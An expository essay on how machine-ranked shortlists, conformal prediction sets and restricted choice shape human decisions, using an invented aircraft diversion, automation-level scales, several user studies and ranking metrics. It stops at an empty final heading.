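# Ranked options in decision support and human responsibility for the final choice

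## How a machine-ranked list reaches the person who decides

A decision aid is a system that proposes or evaluates options while a person makes the final choice. Many decision aids give their advice as a ranking. A diagnostic program lists the diseases that best fit a patient's symptoms, recruiting software sorts applicants, and military planning software ranks possible courses of action. The software scores the options, displays a few of them (the shortlist) with the highest score at the top, and leaves the choice to the doctor, recruiter or commander.

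Ranked lists are appealing because nobody can study four hundred applicants with equal care, or twenty airports in five minutes. But a good part of the decision is made before the person sees anything, and following one case through is the easiest way to see how much.

### One diversion from start to finish

An airliner is two hours into a night flight when one of its hydraulic systems fails. It still flies normally, but its brakes will be weaker and it will need more runway than usual to stop. The destination has a short runway, so the captain gives it up and asks the onboard software where else to land. (The case, its numbers and the software are invented.)

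Several European airlines use a decision procedure for crews called FOR-DEC, which the German Aerospace Center developed for Lufthansa in 1994. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. In the manual version, the two pilots produce the options themselves and weigh them aloud. When they receive a ranked list, the software has already produced the options and weighed their risks and benefits.

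The system first searches its database for airports within fuel range and finds 23. It then applies fixed conditions, removing every airport with a runway under 2,200 metres, a forecast below the legal minimum, or a closing time before the aircraft could arrive, which leaves nine. The captain does not see the other fourteen, most of which are not worth considering. But one of them, closed at night, would turn on its lights for an emergency. The search also missed a military airfield with a very long runway, because the airline's database holds only civil airports. The captain could find either one on a chart or by asking air traffic control, but would have to think of looking.

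Suppose the software then rates each airport from 0 to 1 on closeness, runway margin (the length left after the aircraft has stopped) and weather, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds the results. The standard weights are 0.5 for closeness, 0.3 for runway margin and 0.2 for weather. For airport A the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.69. The table shows the four best airports and the scores they would get if the weights for closeness and runway margin were swapped. The other five score lower with either set of weights.

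| Airport | Closeness | Runway margin | Weather | Score with standard weights | Score with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the standard weights, the order is A, B, C, D. A captain whose aircraft has weak brakes might reasonably care more about runway than closeness, and swapping those weights gives the order B, D, C, A. Both orders are computed correctly. An engineer set the standard weights long before the flight, for diversions in general, and the captain can't see or change them. Adding up the ratings is also a choice, because it lets a short flight make up for a tight runway.

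The software then cuts the list to the top k options, meaning the k options with the highest scores. Here k is 3, so the captain gets A, B and C. D is dropped, although it ranks second for anyone who puts runway first. A prediction set is instead a shortlist whose length varies with the system's uncertainty in each case, so it might hold one airport on a clear night and six in a storm. The coverage of either kind of list is the share of cases in which it contains the correct option. For a list of fixed length, this is usually called top-k accuracy.

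The captain's screen shows three names in order, each with a flying time. It doesn't show the scores, so the captain can't see how close the options were. A leads B by 0.02, and B would be first if its weather rating rose from 0.5 to anything above 0.6. The screen also omits the age of the weather report. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells designers in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, that an automated system should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. The captain's screen shows the output but very little about the other three.

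The captain now chooses, but the software determines how freely. With an advisory list, the captain may enter an airport that the screen does not show. Under restricted choice, the captain may pick only from the three listed. *Automation in ATM System Design* (Perott, 2015) presents a taxonomy by Save and Feuerberg from European air traffic management that has a category for advisory lists. In that category, the system proposes one or more alternatives, and the human may select one of them or come up with another.

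Even when a ranked list is only advisory, looking beyond it takes time. An airliner in cruise covers roughly 14 kilometres a minute, so it travels some 40 kilometres in the three minutes spent reconstructing what the software discarded. By then the fuel figures and perhaps the ranking have changed.

### Five things the same software could have shown

A ranked list is one of several outputs that a designer could build on the same database and the same calculations.

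The software could provide only the weather, runway lengths and predicted fuel at landing for any airport the captain asks about. The captain would then have to think of the candidates and compare them, which takes time, and might forget one. But no ranking would interfere with the captain's judgment, and the captain alone would decide how much each factor matters.

It could show all nine usable airports on a map without ranking them. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, places something close to this at the first of its levels for human roles, where the human makes all the decisions using overviews of all feasible options. D would then appear on the map, though the fixed conditions would still operate out of sight.

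The ranked list of A, B and C adds the weights and the cut. It is quicker to use than the map, and it includes a judgement about which airport is best as well as which airports are possible.

A single recommendation, such as "divert to A", gives the captain nothing on the screen to compare A with, whereas a list of three would at least show B and C. The captain has to remember or search for any alternatives, and in practice the decision narrows from choosing an airport to checking whether anything is wrong with A.

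Or the software could announce that the aircraft will turn towards A in sixty seconds unless someone presses cancel. The captain can still prevent the turn, but doing nothing now counts as consent. If the captain is busy with the hydraulic checklist and doesn't respond, the aircraft turns towards A, whereas in the other four cases it would stay on its present course.

### The ten levels and the four stages

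Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up a scale for differences of this kind in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms and sensors. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale's levels were a response to a popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the levels and adds what each would mean in the diversion.

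| Level | Division of work | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The captain picks an airport and enters it; the autopilot flies there |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The screen shows nine usable airports |
| 3 | The computer helps determine the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The screen shows the airports and marks A |
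| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The screen shows A; the captain enters A or another airport |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The captain presses "accept" and the aircraft turns towards A |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it | The aircraft will turn in sixty seconds unless the captain cancels |
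| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | The aircraft turns, then a message reports the turn |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only on request | The message appears if the captain asks for it |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the human | The message appears if the software rates it important enough |
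| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The software also determines whether a diversion is necessary |

A display that gives only information belongs at level 1, or just above it, since the captain still has to find the options. The unranked set is level 2, the single recommendation is level 4, and the announced turn is level 6. The ranked list fits less neatly. Its top line works as a suggestion the captain need not follow, which is level 3, but the 1978 wording has no separate level for narrowing the options to a few.

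In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the levels and added that step. In their version the computer offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, narrows the selection to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. The list of A, B and C is therefore at level 3 in both versions, in 1978 because it favours A and in 2000 because it leaves out D. Each version reflects only one of the two ways the list affects the captain's choice.

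A small change in the controls can also change the list's level on the scale, even if the text on the screen stays the same. If touching the line for A only highlights it, the captain still has to enter the route, but if touching it sends the aircraft towards A, the last step works like level 5.

Parasuraman and colleagues' larger contribution was to split the job into four stages, based on a simple model of how people process information. A system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision, and acts. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The diversion software collects weather reports and runway data without help (acquisition, high), predicts the fuel left on landing at each airport (analysis, high), proposes three airports in order (selection, medium), and leaves flying the new route to the captain's command (action, low). A ranked list belongs to the third stage,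 but any error in the first two carries through to it.

The boundary between analysis and selection matters most here, because the two look alike on the screen. The system predicts that the aircraft would reach A with four tonnes of fuel, and the fuel gauge will show whether that prediction was correct. It ranks A above B by weighing how close each airport is against how suitable its runway is, and no instrument can measure which should count for more.

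These scales describe arrangements well but are weaker as a guide to design, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* concedes that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant for that use. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), engineers at NASA, objected that the literature they had analysed assumed that every system should aim for complete autonomy; their own method sets a level for each function separately. A more serious doubt concerns prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A single scale from human to machine also implies that more of one means less of the other. If the captain has a slider for the weights and the list re-sorts as it moves, the software does more computing while the captain has more control, which the ten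 levels cannot represent.

### Terms for what happens between the list and the choice

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. A captain who normally compares runway lengths but tonight takes option A because it is at the top of the list shows this bias, even if A turns out to be a fine choice. Automation bias is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions.

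Two kinds of error can follow. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation. Suppose a notice issued that evening has closed half of A's runway. The notice is in the captain's briefing papers but not in the software's database, and the captain diverts to A. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the aircraft is flying to B when the crosswind there rises past its limit. The software has no crosswind alert, and neither pilot checks the new weather report. A commission error does not prove automation bias. If nobody on board had received the runway notice, the captain would still have followed a wrong recommendation, but would not have overlooked any available information.

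Anchoring occurs when the system's ordering of the options shifts the person's own ordering toward it. Before looking at the screen, a captain would have ranked three options C, B, A. After reading the system's list, A, B, C, the captain settles on B, A, C. The captain did not adopt the system's first choice, but the list still moved C from first place to last. Whether this helps or harms the decision depends on which of the captain's two orderings was better.

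Complementarity means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. In the diversion, the software can work out fuel and stopping distance for nine airports in a second, while the captain may know that fog tends to settle around C before dawn, whatever the forecast. Suppose the software's first choice is the best airport in 80 of 100 diversions, and the captain's unaided choice is the best in 75. If the captain picks the best airport 86 times with the list, the pair shows complementarity. If the captain picks it 78 times, the list has helped, but always choosing the software's first option would have done better.

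A system has a human in the loop if it takes no action until a person approves or selects one. The ranked list qualifies because the aircraft holds its course until the captain picks an option. The turn after sixty seconds does not, because it goes ahead if nobody responds. Engineers often call that arrangement a human "on" the loop.

This arrangement is older than ranking software. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial automation, called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach, and a hydraulic failure at night is such a condition. The definition does not specify how much of the deciding the person does. A captain who works through the runway figures with the first officer before choosing B is in the loop, and so is one who selects the top option two seconds after it appears.

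## How the system decides which options to show

The diversion software showed only three airports, so it left out D, which scored only 0.04 less than C. Any system that ranks options needs a rule for how many to show, and researchers have studied four such rules.

The diversion software always lists the k highest-ranked options, so the list fits easily on a screen. But a list of three is too long when one option is almost certain and too short when eight are about equally likely.

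With a score threshold, the system shows every option that scores at least a certain value, such as 0.20, so the length of the list depends on the scores. An engineer has to pick the value. Unless the scores are reliable probabilities, the engineer can't tell from the value alone how often the list will contain the correct option.

A conformal prediction set also has a threshold, but the designer chooses the coverage, say 90%, and past cases with known answers determine how low the threshold must be to reach it.

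A margin rule shows every option whose score is within a set margin of the best score. With a margin of 0.10, the diversion software would have kept D, because D's score of 0.60 is only 0.09 below A's 0.69. But the rule compares options only with the best one, so if every airport in range is bad, the captain still gets a long list of them.

The rules can give very different results. Suppose a program examines photographs of rashes and assigns probabilities to eight possible diagnoses, adding up to 1. The table uses invented numbers to show how many diagnoses a doctor would see for each of three patients.

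| Rule | Patient 1: 0.50, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06, 0.03, others near zero | Patient 2: 0.92, others sharing 0.08 | Patient 3: 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and five at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold of 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conformal set with a threshold of 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin of 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

An empty list doesn't help a doctor. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, handled empty lists by letting people choose from every option. Another solution is to always include the top option, whatever its score.

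### Building a conformal prediction set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the common version of the method, split conformal prediction. For the rash program with 90% coverage, it works like this:

1. Collect calibration cases, meaning cases with known answers that the program did not train on. Here they are 19 patients whose diagnosis a biopsy later settled.
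2. Run the program on each patient, note the probability it gave to the true diagnosis, and subtract that from one. If the program gave the true diagnosis 0.70, the patient's score is 0.30. A high score means that the program gave the truth little probability.
3. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the coverage by the number of calibration cases plus one, rounding up if necessary. This gives 0.90 × 20 = 18, so take the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
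5. For a new patient, show every diagnosis for which one minus the probability is at most 0.85. In other words, show every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

Patient 1 therefore gets three diagnoses (0.50, 0.25 and 0.16) and patient 2 gets one. In symbols, the list for a patient *x* contains every diagnosis *y* with 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *q*, where *q* is the 0.85 from step 4.

Using the 18th score gives the list a 90% chance of including the true diagnosis, provided the new patient is no different in kind from the other 19. The new patient's score is unknown because the true diagnosis is unknown, but when added to the other 19 scores, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. The chance that it ranks 18th or lower is therefore 18/20, or 90%, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis passes the test in step 5 and appears on the list. The "plus one" in step 4 counts the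 new patient. With fewer than nine calibration cases, 90% coverage would require a rank that does not exist, so the list would have to include every diagnosis.

This argument holds even if the program is poor. A poor program gives many true diagnoses a low probability, which lowers the threshold and makes the lists longer. The lists keep their coverage, but a list of every diagnosis is useless. Designers can also replace the score in step 2. One popular variant, RAPS, adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the option being scored, and penalises unlikely options to keep the lists short.

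The method needs cases where the right answer is known. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but there is no way to establish whether airport B would have been better than airport A on a particular night. An airline could ask a panel of captains to choose the best airport for each past diversion. Coverage would then be the share of cases in which the list includes the panel's choice.

### What 90% means

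The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 19 old cases and the new one doesn't change their joint probabilities. If the clinic buys a different camera, or an outbreak makes one rash much more common, the old cases no longer represent the new ones and the 90% guarantee may fail. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that reweight the old cases to account for such changes, and others that adjust the threshold as misses are discovered.

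Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 patients have common rashes and 100 have rare ones. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 94% of the common cases and 54% of the rare ones, 846 + 54 = 900 lists are correct. That is the promised 90%, but nearly half the patients with rare rashes get a list without their disease. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Designers can aim for 90% within chosen groups, such as age bands, but this takes more calibration data.

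The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, so coverage with any one set may be lower. With only 19 cases, drawn independently at random, there is about a one in twelve chance that the finished system's true coverage is below 80%. The typical deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases roughly halve it.

Doctors might easily miss all this. According to *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, prediction sets appeal in medicine partly because they resemble the differential diagnoses doctors already use. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly call the method "personalized" or "individualized". If a fourth patient has one diagnosis at 0.40 and five at 0.12, only the first passes the threshold of 0.15,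 so the doctor sees a single diagnosis from a system with 90% coverage. If the probabilities are accurate, that diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right. The prediction set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so the doctor has to work that out unless the screen adds an order or scores.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

The statistical guarantee on lists of varying length doesn't establish that they help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do in a preregistered randomised trial. Participants recruited online each did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles (20 possible answers), identifying the emotion in Reddit comments (10), or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (10). They worked with no help, with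 the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. The lists were advisory.

To compare the model's top three options fairly with conformal sets, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top three missed the correct answer on the calibration data, then built conformal sets with the same error rate. They told participants the coverage but not the model's scores or how it ranked the options. Participants practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every choice.

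The conformal sets averaged 1.68 options for the objects, 2.49 for the emotions and 1.82 for the names. People were more accurate with them than with the top three in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the test data, the conformal sets contained the correct answer slightly less often than the top three (91.8% against 94.4% for the emotions), so better coverage can't explain the gain. Cresswell and colleagues attribute it to the information about uncertainty that people get from the varying length of the sets. But the conformal sets were also shorter on average, and because the trial matched coverage but not length, it can't show whether the gain came from the varying length or the shorter sets.

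Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave people a much harder task in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its score, its top ten with scores, or a conformal set in order of confidence but without scores. Everyone could search all 1,000 labels and enter one that the display did not show.

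Four of each participant's 16 images were like those the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost to imitate conditions missing from the model's training data. They also sorted the images by whether they were easy or hard for the model and whether the conformal set was relatively short or long.

In summary, they report that conformal sets did worse than top-k lists on familiar images and better on unfamiliar ones. The detailed results, some of which appear below, are more mixed.

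| Images | Average length of conformal set | Accuracy with top 1 | Accuracy with top 10 | Accuracy with conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, familiar or not, the conformal sets did no better than the top-k lists and often did worse. They did best on hard unfamiliar images and on hard familiar images with short sets, although the uncertainty ranges overlap in the latter case. When the sets for hard familiar images grew to about 51 options, accuracy with them fell to 52.8%. Difficulty and set length therefore describe the pattern better than familiarity does.

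The conformal sets had an advantage on hard unfamiliar images because they had grown to dozens of options and so contained the correct label more often. The top ten contained it for 60% of the images with shorter sets and only 20% of those with longer ones, while the conformal sets contained it for 90% of the images in both groups. Coverage was not guaranteed, since spoiled images are not exchangeable with clean ones. Zhang and colleagues observed that coverage on unfamiliar images stayed around 80% when they tried other selections, but a different kind of disturbance might have lowered it substantially.

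The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Fixed lists | 3 options, no scores | 1 or 10 options, with scores |
| Average length of conformal lists | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2.6 to 91, depending on the type of image |
| Coverage of fixed and conformal lists | Nearly equal | Very different on hard unfamiliar images |
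| Test cases | Same kind as the calibration cases | Three quarters deliberately spoiled |

The conformal list was on average shorter than the top-k list in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, but far longer than ten labels in much of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Users in the two studies therefore faced nearly opposite comparisons. The scores also complicate the comparison, because on easy images only the top-k users could see that the model was confident. Together, the results favour conformal lists when they are short or when a fixed list would usually miss the answer. They do not support showing people 20 labels when the model's first answer is almost certainly right.

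### Taking away the other options

Both experiments used advisory lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked whether people would do better if they had to choose from the list. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, truck and oven. One version restricted participants to the listed categories, and the advisory version added an "Other" button that opened all 16. Unaided participants were right 76.0% of the time, and the image classifier alone was right 84.8%.

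Restricted choice gave higher accuracy than the advisory list at every competitive coverage setting. An advisory list lets people choose an option outside it, which can help when the list omits the correct answer, but people also do this when the list contains it. Suppose a list contains the correct answer in 90 of 100 cases. Under restricted choice, people get the other ten wrong. If people with an advisory list would get four of those ten right, restriction is more accurate only if it prevents more than four mistakes among the 90.

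Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with a count from the advisory version. People found the correct answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the correct one. The count is suggestive, but some of those wrong answers must have come from people who stayed on the list and chose a wrong option from it, which restricting people to the list would not have prevented.

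Their system also does not aim for a fixed coverage level such as 90%. Higher coverage means longer lists, and people choose less accurately from longer lists, at least when the images are not too easy. People get the most right at a setting somewhere between very short lists, which often miss the answer, and very long ones, which hardly help. The 120 calibration images in this experiment allowed only 120 possible settings, and the direct way to find the best one is to try them all on people.

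Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. They also assume that someone who picks a wrong answer when the right one is on the list would have failed with any longer list. Under this assumption, one response shows what would have happened at half or more of the settings still in question, so about seven responses are enough instead of 120. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with the same image and a different list. But the search performed well in the experiment, and its results got only gradually worse when the researchers scrambled the data to violate the assumption.

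The participants were not experts, and the noise affected all the information they had. A doctor who has also examined the patient might rescue far more than four cases in ten. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for tests with professionals.

### The best list may leave out the likeliest option

All the lists so far include every option from the top of the ranking down to some cutoff. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be a mistake when the person can choose only from the list, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

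Their example has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses answers 2 and 3 with each other, but often confuses either one with answer 1. With all three on the list, the expert is right a third of the time when the correct answer is 1, and 60% of the time when it is 2 or 3. Overall accuracy is 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.49. A list of only answers 1 and 2 gives 0.41, and answer 1 alone gives 0.40. A conformal method always adds options in order from most to least probable, so these are the only lists it can produce here, apart from an empty one.

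If the system removes answer 1, the most likely one, accuracy rises to 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, because the expert can always tell 2 from 3 and so is right whenever either one is correct. The shorter list has lower coverage (60% instead of 100%) but leads to more correct decisions.

Finding the best list is hard in general. Sixteen options already allow 65,535 non-empty lists, and De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless the P ≠ NP conjecture is false. Even getting close to the best list is hard in the worst case. Their shortcut builds a list one option at a time, adding whichever option most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, or harms it least. It does this with only the top-ranked option as a candidate, then with the top two, then the top three, and so on, and keeps the best list it finds. The expert's estimated accuracy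 with that list is never lower than with a conformal list based on the same ranking.

The method needs a table of how often the expert mistakes each answer for each of the others. In simulations on the same kind of noisy photographs as before, with the heaviest noise, the simulated expert was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 87.4% with the new ones. With the lightest noise, the expert was right 95.7% of the time with either kind of list. Conformal lists are therefore not the best possible, but they were close on these images. The simulated experts behaved exactly as the method assumed. Real experts' confusions are harder to estimate, so the new lists' small advantage could shrink or disappear.

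### A wildfire game with some moves removed

In much expert work, unlike in sorting photographs, each choice changes the next situation. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested restricted choice in a game where this happens, with 1,600 online participants who each played ten rounds.

The game shows a forest as a grid of 100 squares, some of them on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning square, and the fire then spreads at random to some neighbouring squares. A square left burning goes out after three turns. The round ends when no fire remains, and the player's score is the number of squares still green.

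An AI agent that had learned the game assigned a value to extinguishing each burning square. The system rescaled these values from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, and let players choose only moves within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 0.10, players could choose any move worth at least 0.90, and the other burning squares appeared faded. A margin of 0 leaves almost nothing but the highest-valued move, while a margin of 1 allows every move. If the designer finds the best margin, average results should be at least as good as those of the agent or the player alone.

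To find the best margin, Straitouri and colleagues first had the system add a small random amount, usually around 0.01, to the value of every move except the best one. A tiny change in the margin then only slightly changes a move's chance of appearing, so the results at 0.10 also help estimate those at 0.11. The search tests the middle of each half of the range, 0.25 and 0.75, and drops either half if it does much worse than the other. It then splits what remains in two and tests each piece with more games. On the recorded results, this search came closer to the best margin than an evenly spaced search with the same number of games.

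With the best margin, around 0.1, aided players did 29.65% better than unaided ones and 2.31% better than the agent alone. These percentages essentially compare how many squares caught fire, so the gain over unaided players is best read as roughly 30% fewer squares lost rather than 30% more forest saved.

Most of the improvement came from the agent, which on its own far outperformed unaided players. The 2.31% gain is more interesting because it means that people added something by choosing among moves the agent rated almost equal. It is also less certain, because the researchers tried dozens of margins and reported the gain for the best one on the same games, which tends to overstate the gain. Still, players beat the agent at several margins, and the difference at the best one was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The study used only one toy game and had no advisory version, so it can't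 show whether players would have done as well with the other moves faded but still available.

### When the correct option is missing

Under restricted choice, a person can be right only when the list contains the right option. With 90% coverage, it is missing in one case in ten, so even an expert will get that case wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez openly accept this limit, and point out that aircraft already have systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is imperfect because a system that stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft removes an action that is almost never right, whereas a shortlist may remove an option merely because it ranked fourth.

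In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the top ten labels included the correct one for only 20% of the hard unfamiliar images, those with the longest conformal sets. Participants restricted to those ten labels could have scored at most about 20%. They were allowed to answer outside the list and scored 30.1%, so at least ten points came from labels that were not on it. People shown no list scored 52.2% on the same images, so the freedom to answer outside the list made up for only part of the harm from showing it.

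Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients are harmed by the missing options. Suppose patient 1's fifth diagnosis, at 0.03, is a skin lymphoma that looks like eczema in photographs. The conformal list would leave it out for this patient and for most others with lymphoma, because their photographs look like everyone else's. Overall coverage would barely change. A doctor with an advisory list can still order a biopsy because missing a cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary test, but under restricted choice the doctor can't act on that judgement. The example by De Toni and colleagues is more extreme, because the list that gives the most correct answers overall guarantees a wrong one in the 40% of cases where answer 1 is correct.

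Restricting the choice can also make failures harder to notice. If doctors must choose one of three diagnoses, the records will show a listed diagnosis for every patient, even after a new camera has cut the coverage to 70%. The drop won't show up in the records unless someone later checks the true diagnoses. An "Other" button may reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did with the noisy photographs, but a sudden rise in its use would be a sign that the lists were omitting the correct diagnosis more often. The button also lets the doctor reject the list, which affects how far anyone can hold the doctor responsible for the choice.

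## Which performance measures matter when a person picks from a list

A hospital that compares two programs for ranking options by a single score, such as coverage, may buy the wrong one. Suppose two programs each rank the same eight possible diagnoses for five patients with rashes, and biopsies later reveal each patient's true diagnosis. The table shows, with invented numbers, where each program ranked the true diagnosis.

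| Program | Rank of the true diagnosis, patients 1 to 5 | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 6, 8 | 60% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Y | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 20% | 100% | 0.57 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the program's first option is correct. It matters most when the program acts by itself or its users always accept the first option. Top-3 accuracy suits a doctor who considers all three diagnoses on the screen. By that measure Y is far better, although its first option is usually wrong.

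Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across cases, of one divided by the rank of the correct option, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0.33. It suits people who read down from the top and stop at the first acceptable option, as many do with search results. X scores best on this measure because moving the correct option from first place to second lowers the score for that case by 0.5, as much as moving it from second place off the list. That penalty makes little sense for a doctor who reads all three options.

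Discounted cumulative gain is for lists on which several options are useful to different degrees. Someone grades each option's usefulness, divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the option's rank, and adds up the results. The divisors are 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third. If a panel of captains gives airports A, B and C grades of 1, 3 and 2, the software's order, A, B, C, scores 1 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 3.89. The best order, B, C, A, would score 4.76, so the software's list gets 82% of the possible total. The measure is sensible for a recruiter who will interview several of the applicants on a list, but poor for a captain, who can land at only one airport.

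When lists vary in length, their average length matters as well as their coverage. Conformal methods fix the coverage in advance, so their performance depends on the size of the sets (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*). Smaller sets are better unless they are empty.

Apart from the grades in discounted cumulative gain, these scores treat all wrong options alike. The loss from a choice is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the person chose. Suppose program P misses the best airport in 20 of 100 diversions and each miss adds a 30-minute delay, while program Q misses it in only 5 but each miss adds five hours. The average loss is 6 minutes with P and 15 minutes with Q, so P is better despite being wrong four times as often. Loss is the right measure when some errors are much worse than others. But someone has to put a value on every option,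 and a delay and a runway overrun have no obvious common unit.

### From the list to the choice

Because a person under restricted choice can pick only from the list, the success rate is the product of two chances:

success rate = chance that the list contains the best option × chance that the person picks it when it is there

Suppose system A has a top-1 accuracy of 80% and a top-3 accuracy of 84%, while system B has 70% and 95%. A person who picks correctly 90% of the time when a list of three contains the answer succeeds in 0.84 × 0.90 = 75.6% of cases with A and 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% with B. A buyer who compares only top-1 accuracy would still choose A, which is the better system for a person who always takes the first option. That person succeeds in 80% of cases with A and 70% with B.

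Most people probably do some of each, checking the list in some cases and accepting the first option in others.

| Share of cases accepted unchecked | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.6% | 85.5% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 75% | 78.9% | 73.9% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

The lines cross where people accept 49.7% of cases unchecked. B is the better system below that rate, and A is better above it. The buyer can't tell from the systems' scores which is better, because that depends on how often their users will accept a case unchecked.

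A's first option is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the rest of its list adds only four more. A person who checks the list can therefore gain at most four cases but could lose up to 80. With A, checking makes the results worse unless the person picks correctly in more than 80/84 = 95.2% of the cases where the right option is listed. With B, the threshold is 70/95 = 73.7%.

The example uses the same 90% rate for both systems, which may overstate B's performance. When the answer is on the list, it is at the top 95% of the time with A and 74% with B, so anyone who leans towards the top of a list will pick correctly more often with A. A person who always checks will still do better with B as long as their rate with B is above 79.6%.

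A bigger assumption is that people skip the check at random. Suppose instead that they skip it only when they can tell the first option is right, which with B happens in 50 of every 100 cases. They get all 50 right. The list contains the answer in 45 of the other 50 cases, and they choose it 90% of the time, which adds 40.5 correct choices and brings the total to 90.5%. Accepting half of the cases unchecked would then be better than checking everything.

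When a list is advisory, a person can choose an answer that isn't on it. Someone who finds the correct answer in 40% of the cases where the list omits it gains 6.4 points with A, which omits it more often, and 2 points with B. Any correct answers they lose by choosing an answer outside a list that contains the correct one reduce these gains.

Real systems also change rank depending on how many of their answers are counted. Wizwand's *Clinical Diagnosis on RareBench HMS subset*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, compares models on 88 rare-disease cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the right diagnosis first in 47.7% of them and OpenAI's o4-mini in 43.2%. Gemini still led by one percentage point on the top three answers, but o4-mini led by three points on the top five and by almost six on the top ten (76.1% to 70.5%). On a second page, Wizwand's *Differential Diagnosis on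 DDxBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 on first answers (42.7% to 40.7%) but trails it on the top three (56.0% to 61.3%). These gaps are small. In the rare-disease test, they amount to four patients for first answers and five for the top ten, so another set of patients could easily reverse them.

### Two noisy rankings

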